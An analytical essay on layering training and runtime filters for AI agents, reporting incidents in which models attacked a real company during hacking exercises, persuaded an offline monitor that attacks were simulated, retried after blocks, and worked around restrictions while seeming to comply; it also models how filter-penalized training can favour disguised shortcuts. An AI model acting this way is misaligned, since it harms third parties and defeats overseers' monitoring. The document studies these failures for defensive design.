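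Anthropic's training experiments give some idea of why Mythos 5 did so badly. The company trained one version of the model on early alignment exercises, such as tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. It trained a second version without those exercises and also penalized it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

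Anthropic later took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a broader set of alignment exercises. A language model scored each version's biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The halfway version averaged 5.2, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the retrained version averaged 2.8. Both finished versions came from the same halfway version, so this is reasonably good evidence that the exercises help. But the scores come from simulated scenarios and don't show how often the retrained version would attack a real company. Anthropic also found no single cause for the bias. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for several recent models and did not become more common as training went on.

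### What the filters would have stopped

The reruns suggest that Opus 4.7 needed a stated scope, the research model needed a way to give up, and Mythos 5 probably needed different training. A filter can be used without diagnosing what each model needs. Isolation would have done even more, since Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the models in it behave.

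For the three main incidents, Anthropic reports how much of each record its existing safeguards would have flagged or blocked:

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode: actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, but only after the model wrote about the harm |

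Anthropic also tested its new live monitors, which halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. They caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic gives no rates. This was the easiest of the tests because it had built the monitors to detect sandbox escapes.

The cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, because a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. But the block would have come within the first 7,000 tokens, as soon as it was clear that the task was a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, because they detect hacking whether or not it is authorized. This makes them a strong safeguard on a public product, but their false-block rate would be too high for a hacking exercise to run.

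Auto mode, which is designed to check authorization, would have stopped two of the three incidents. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, and auto mode blocked it again. There were few reruns, and Anthropic can't say how often Mythos 5 would eventually have gotten past auto mode.

The shares in the table aren't detection rates, since some of the actions were harmless. They do affect how soon auto mode would reach its limit of three blocks in a row and call in a person. If each action has an independent chance $p$ of a block, the average number of actions before that happens is

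$$\frac{1-p^3}{(1-p)\,p^3},$$

which is about 7 for Mythos 5 and about 3,100 for the research model. The limit of twenty blocks per session would come sooner for the research model, after about 286 actions, but an unattended exercise has nobody to ask.

Anthropic suggests that auto mode did so badly on the research model because the model's record looked like a normal exercise and auto mode was instructed not to block intended exercise activity. The prompt never stated which systems were in scope, so neither the model nor the filter had that information. The filters in the branch-deletion experiments failed for much the same reason.

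The offline monitor uses a language model to review transcripts after the fact, so it can report an attack but can't stop one. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. Auto mode avoids this problem by withholding the agent's explanations from its classifier.

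But hiding the reasoning from the monitor would have been the wrong choice for the research model. In that incident, the monitor raised a flag only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and it flagged none of the commands or results. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either version raises a flag. That would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

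## What happens when the layers are combined

An unacceptable action takes effect only if the agent proposes it and the filter allows it. The share of an agent's actions that are both unacceptable and executed is the rate at which it proposes unacceptable actions times the filter's miss rate. Multiplying these rates can make two mediocre layers look very good, which is the usual argument for defence in depth, the practice of stacking safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends on how often the layers fail together and on how people and agents react to blocks.

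### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them unacceptable, and a filter checks each one. The filter misses 17% of unacceptable actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable ones, the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode in March. Further training then cuts the number of unacceptable proposals from 10 to 1. Both of these counts are invented.

| | Before the training | After the training |
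|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable proposals | 10 | 1 |
| Unacceptable actions executed | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| Correct blocks | 8.3 | 0.83 |
| False blocks | 40 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 17%, about 1 in 6 | 2%, about 1 in 50 |

Harm falls tenfold, as one would hope, but the number of blocks hardly changes. False blocks come from acceptable actions, and the agent still proposes nearly 10,000 of those. With $q$ for the proposal rate, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

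$$\frac{q(1-m)}{q(1-m) + (1-q)f}.$$

The developer would have to cut the false-block rate about tenfold, to 0.04%, to keep this share at one in six after a tenfold drop in $q$.

A user who finds that 49 out of 50 blocks are mistakes will be tempted to turn the filter off. Koch warns that runtime safety "will be bypassed in practice" if it destroys usability. Auto mode's retries reduce the annoyance, but each false block still takes time.

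Switching the filter off after the training would lose most of the training's benefit. One unacceptable action would get through, compared with 0.17 with the filter on and 1.7 before the training. If the training had cut the 10 unacceptable proposals only to 3, a user who switched the filter off would be worse off than before the training, with 3 unacceptable actions getting through instead of 1.7.

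### When both layers fail in the same situations

Multiplying the two rates gives the right answer only if the miss rate describes the unacceptable actions that this particular agent proposes. Developers often measure it on something else, such as synthetic attacks or an older model's mistakes. The difference can be large if the situations that mislead the agent also mislead the filter. In this invented example, nine situations in ten are clear and the rest are ambiguous:

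| Situation | Share of situations | Proposal rate | Miss rate | Unacceptable and executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.01% | 2% | 0.0002% |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Average | | 0.109% | 7.8% | 0.060% |

The product of the two averages is 0.0085%, but the true rate is about 0.06%, seven times as high. Write $q(x)$ and $m(x)$ for the two rates in situation $x$. If chance alone decides the outcome within each situation, the average rate of executed harm is

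$$\mathbb{E}[q(x)\,m(x)] = \mathbb{E}[q(x)]\;\mathbb{E}[m(x)] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(q(x), m(x)\big).$$

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two rates tend to be high in the same situations. Here it is about 0.052%, so it accounts for most of the harm. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives the same correction for any two redundant components. If their failures have a positive covariance, the probability that both fail is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

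More than nine in ten of this agent's unacceptable proposals come from ambiguous situations, so the filter misses 55% of them. Multiplying the agent's 0.109% rate of unacceptable proposals by 55% gives the correct rate of unacceptable actions that get past the filter, 0.06%. A developer who tested the filter on unacceptable actions spread evenly over everyday situations would measure a miss rate of 7.8% and expect far less harm.

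In this example, training that removed every unacceptable proposal in clear situations would lower the proposal rate by 8% but executed harm by only 0.3%. Making the ambiguous situations clear would lower executed harm by a factor of about 300. Unstated authorization is a real source of such ambiguity, since it caused both agents and filters to make errors in the experiments with scope statements.

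The covariance can also be negative. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) explains a model by Littlewood and Miller in which each method of designing programs has a difficulty function, the probability that a program designed that way fails on a given input. If different inputs are difficult for two methods, their programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

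If the filter's two miss rates were swapped, it would miss 60% in clear situations and 2% in ambiguous ones. Its average miss rate would rise from 7.8% to 54%, and anyone who tested it alone would reject it. But with this agent, it would cut executed harm to 0.0074%, about an eighth of what the original filter allows.

An attacker can succeed more often by choosing the situation. Against the original filter, someone who always created an ambiguous situation would succeed in 0.6% of attempts, ten times the average.

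### Evidence on shared failures

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. Nogueira and colleagues later found a similar pattern in programs written by twelve language models. Combining five programs by majority vote produced less than half the improvement expected from independent failures.

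Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared failures among filters for agents. (This is a different Yang from the one whose team tested scope statements.) The study used 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which a filter should have blocked 560. One filter consisted of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and four others were language models acting as judges. Two of the pairings had these miss rates, with a referral to a person counting as a catch:

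| Pair of filters | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the rate at which both filters miss and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges come to 1.3 layers, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 1.5. The rules and the judge come to 2.1, with an interval of 1.7 to 2.5. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

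A filter's score on its own was also a poor guide to what it adds to a combination. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule filter's miss rate by a fifth. But when Yang added these rules to a combination of the existing rules and any three of the judges, they caught nothing new, because the judges had already caught the cases they covered.

The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they weren't written for, so these results don't show that a few text patterns make a good second layer everywhere. Yang also couldn't establish statistically that the rules and the judges fail independently. It is safer to conclude that any dependence was too small to detect in this sample. No attacker in the tests adapted to the filters, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that match none of them.

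The study compares filters with one another, so it doesn't show how a filter fails alongside a trained agent. But it does give a reason for concern about the common practice of pairing an agent with a language-model filter. Both are language models interpreting the same request, so they may misread it in the same way, as two judges do. A fixed deny rule doesn't interpret the request, so it wouldn't share that mistake. An agent can also persuade the layer that checks it, as when Mythos 5's written reasoning convinced an offline monitor that the model's attack was part of an exercise.

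Shared failures also limit what a developer gains by combining training methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to be aligned early in training. Three techniques that developers can adopt cheaply, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, share nearly all of their weaknesses.

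Dung and Mai based that comparison on theoretical judgement and call it exploratory. They left out monitoring but thought it was promising because it differs so much from training. They also conclude that researchers should often choose a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The swapped filter in the example above shows how they could be right.

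*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that a developer who wants to argue that an agent is safe first monitor the rate of unrelated failures and show that they won't coincide dangerously often. The developer then has to list the ways failures could be related and show that each is unlikely. For instance, the agent might coordinate with the models that watch it, or it might find one strategy that fools all of them. Counting past failures helps with the first task but much less with the second, because a strategy nobody has used leaves no failures to count.

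### Substitutes or complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable. Training and filtering are partly substitutes in this sense for any harm that both can prevent. In the earlier example, cutting unacceptable proposals from 10 to 1 prevents 9 harmful actions without a filter, but only about 1.5 with one. Halving the filter's miss rate prevents 0.85 harmful actions before the training and 0.085 after it.

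For some harms, one layer can nearly replace the other. In the simulated town, blocking every call to a crime tool prevented those crimes regardless of the agents' alignment. In the Trajectory Labs test, the Claude models resisted so many attacks by themselves that auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

The filter may still be worth adding after training, even though its incremental benefit is smaller. In the example, it stops 83% of unacceptable actions both before and after training, assuming the actions that remain after training aren't mostly ones the filter misses. For an agent that could delete a company's only copy of its data, reducing such deletions from 1 to 0.17 could easily justify 40 false blocks. An agent that formats documents probably doesn't need the filter.

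The case for having both is much stronger when only one of them can reach a harm. Let $q_1$ be the rate of unacceptable actions that the filter can judge, and $q_2$ the rate of harmful conduct that no action filter would recognize, such as false reports and subtly wrong code. Total harm is then

$$H = q_1 m + q_2.$$

Suppose the agent in the example also gives 5 false reports for every 10,000 actions. Before the training, total harm is 6.7. A perfect filter would lower it only to 5. Reducing it further would take better training or a check outside the agent's loop, such as code review.

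Training can't reach some other harms in time, because retraining takes much longer than adding a deny rule. A company might decide this morning that nobody may change its billing system until Friday, or someone might discover a new attack after the model's release. (Steering could also carry a new rule, though less reliably.)

In these cases, each layer covers a gap in the other, but economists would call them independent rather than complementary, because a better filter doesn't change the value of training against false reports.

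Training and filtering can also be true complements. Training an agent to respect a block helps only if something blocks it. If a filter misses 17% of unacceptable actions, an agent that tries one and stops to ask when blocked will get it through 17% of the time, compared with 43% for an agent that makes up to three independent attempts. Training the persistent agent to stop after one block would therefore cut the harm by about 60%.

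Koch describes a similar relationship between filters and system design. Enforcing a list of approved suppliers is far easier if the purchasing agent has only purchasing tools and a limited login. With a broader set of tools, the agent would have other ways to place an order, and the filter would have to recognize all of them.

Across the whole range of harms that an agent can cause, the two layers complement each other and neither can replace the other. This isn't true of many particular harms, so a developer who has to choose between the layers needs to know which harms matter most in that deployment.

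### Using blocks as training data

A developer could use a filter's log of blocked actions as training examples of what the agent should avoid, but many of the blocks may be mistakes. In the first example, 40 of the 48 blocks were mistakes, so most of the training examples would discourage acceptable work. The log would also omit the 1.7 unacceptable actions that the filter allowed, which are the ones that training most needs to correct.

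A reviewer therefore has to check the blocks and, separately, look for misses among the allowed actions. After the training, the reviewer would have to read about fifty blocks to find one correct one, so collecting this data takes more work as the agent improves. Flags can also reveal faults in the training itself. Anthropic has used flags from its monitors to find environments that reward cheating, which lets it fix the environment instead of penalizing the model for each attempt.

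A more serious problem arises when the filter's verdict becomes part of the reward. Suppose an agent can complete a training task honestly or take a forbidden shortcut, and the shortcut comes in an obvious form that the filter always blocks and a disguised form that it never blocks. Honest work earns a reward of $3\beta$, a blocked shortcut earns nothing, and an undetected shortcut earns $5\beta$ because it works more often. Training multiplies the old probabilities by $e^3$, 1 and $e^5$ and rescales them:

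| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 90% | 92% |
| Obvious shortcut, blocked | 9% | 0.5% |
| Disguised shortcut, allowed | 1% | 7.6% |

The agent takes a forbidden shortcut almost as often as before (8% of the time instead of 10%), but the filter now misses 94% of these shortcuts instead of 10%, so the executed harm is more than seven times as high. The number of blocks falls by about 95%, and a developer who watched only that number might conclude that the agent had learned to behave. The calculation does not assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

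The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the shortcut earning a higher reward than honest work. If an undetected shortcut earned the same reward as honest work, $3\beta$, the disguised form would stay at about 1%. The risk is therefore greatest where a training environment already rewards cheating, and a filter that misses some forms of cheating then determines which form survives.

In August 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a modified version of its live sandbox monitor, meant to give the model no incentive to evade it. The company doesn't describe the change. One option would be to discard flagged attempts without scoring them, but this would only remove the penalty for getting caught, and a disguised shortcut that succeeded would still earn its reward.

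Similarly, Anthropic tries to avoid training on a model's written reasoning because doing so could teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. A developer can also keep one filter out of training and use it only for testing. If the training filter starts blocking much less while the test filter flags as much as before, the agent has probably learned to get past the training filter. This works only if the two filters have different blind spots, which Yang's results suggest is hard to achieve with two language models.

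### Restrictions that agents work around

An agent may treat a restriction as one more problem to solve to finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes worked around limits on their access or tools, with minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company doesn't say in what share of runs this happened.

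Li and colleagues wrote 900 high-risk tasks to provoke this behaviour in agents built on the open-source program OpenClaw, with GPT-5.2 as the model. Each task combined a goal with a restriction or stop signal, and the agent failed if it carried on towards the restricted goal. It failed in 63% of tasks. Adding publicly available safety skills lowered the failure rate to 58%, and a system that managed the agent's skills more closely lowered it to 59%.

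In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added a warning or switched to a milder-looking step, and then kept making progress towards the same goal. Someone who read only its replies would have overestimated how well the restriction worked.

The add-on skills mostly change how an agent approaches a task, so the result is stronger evidence about steering than about action filters. The tasks also came from a pool of adversarial prompts, so the 63% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. But the behaviour matters for any filter that lets an agent continue after a block. If the agent then looks for another route, the filter may handle its next proposal worse, and the miss rate measured on first attempts no longer applies.

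### Which layer should come first

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, prioritize external limits. They think hard guarantees from the technology itself are practically impossible, partly because of their experience with DBOT, a system of agents that imitates the stock valuations of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. Damodaran gives the same valuation each time if nothing has changed, but only about two-thirds of DBOT's valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average. A new model that was supposed to flatter users less also made DBOT more pessimistic about financial markets.

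They conclude that lawmakers and companies should decide how much variation is acceptable for each use and regulate it accordingly. For example, an AI companion might need age checks, and a financial product might have to disclose how much its answers vary.

The argument works well against treating training as a guarantee. It also works against language-model filters, since Claude Code's filter didn't always give the same verdict either. But variation is different from misalignment, because an agent could harmlessly phrase a report in ten different ways or delete the wrong branch every time. Dhar and Sedoc mostly propose laws and compliance procedures as guardrails, which would pressure companies to use safeguards but wouldn't settle whether to use training or filters.

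Li and colleagues argue that agents need controllability in addition to both layers. A controllable agent reliably yields when someone with authority stops, redirects or restricts it, and otherwise works normally. They argue that alignment alone isn't enough, and that current guardrails react to single steps and don't persist. If a user tells an agent to stop touching the server, for example, the order should still hold forty turns later, after the agent has started a subagent and condensed its conversation.

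That is a weakness in current systems, including auto mode, which can lose a restriction the user stated in conversation. But the architecture that Li and colleagues sketch routes every tool call through a control layer with a lasting record of what is forbidden. An action filter with a memory, like the two-state automaton for the salary file, already does part of this. Their proposal seems more like a demanding specification for the runtime layer than a third layer, and they acknowledge that no complete solution exists yet. Like any action filter, it would also be limited in catching false reports and wrong advice.

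Bandara and colleagues, by contrast, start with the agent's own reasoning about its rules.

Others don't give any layer priority. Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth against misuse in its 2025 paper on its approach to AI safety, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, according to Dung and Mai. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) place a check at every stage of an agent's work, including screening what it reads, verifying its plans, restricting its tools and looking for anomalies afterwards. Such a list helps a developer notice an unprotected stage, but it doesn't show whether the checks would fail together.

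After its hacking exercises went wrong, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, and needed several. It added a procedure for verifying that the environment is sealed, alongside written boundaries and live monitoring. These safeguards have fairly different weaknesses. For instance, a mistake in the network settings doesn't make a written boundary unclear, although a reckless model might ignore the boundary.

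In Koch's method, an organization first writes down the details of each requirement: who may do what to which resource, under what condition, what happens otherwise, what evidence the system will record, and who is responsible. It then assigns the requirement to the system's design, a runtime check, later audits, or several of these, and sends ambiguous high-impact decisions to a person. Under this method, assigning a rule to the wrong place is a design failure even if the software enforces the rule perfectly.

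Koch's method avoids ranking the layers in general, which suits the mixture of substitutes and complements described above. But Koch hasn't tested it on working agents, and its design stage covers tools, permissions and system architecture but not model training. An organization that followed it would know where to put a spending limit, but would have a harder time placing a rule like "don't claim to have checked the backups when you haven't", because compliance depends heavily on the model it chooses.
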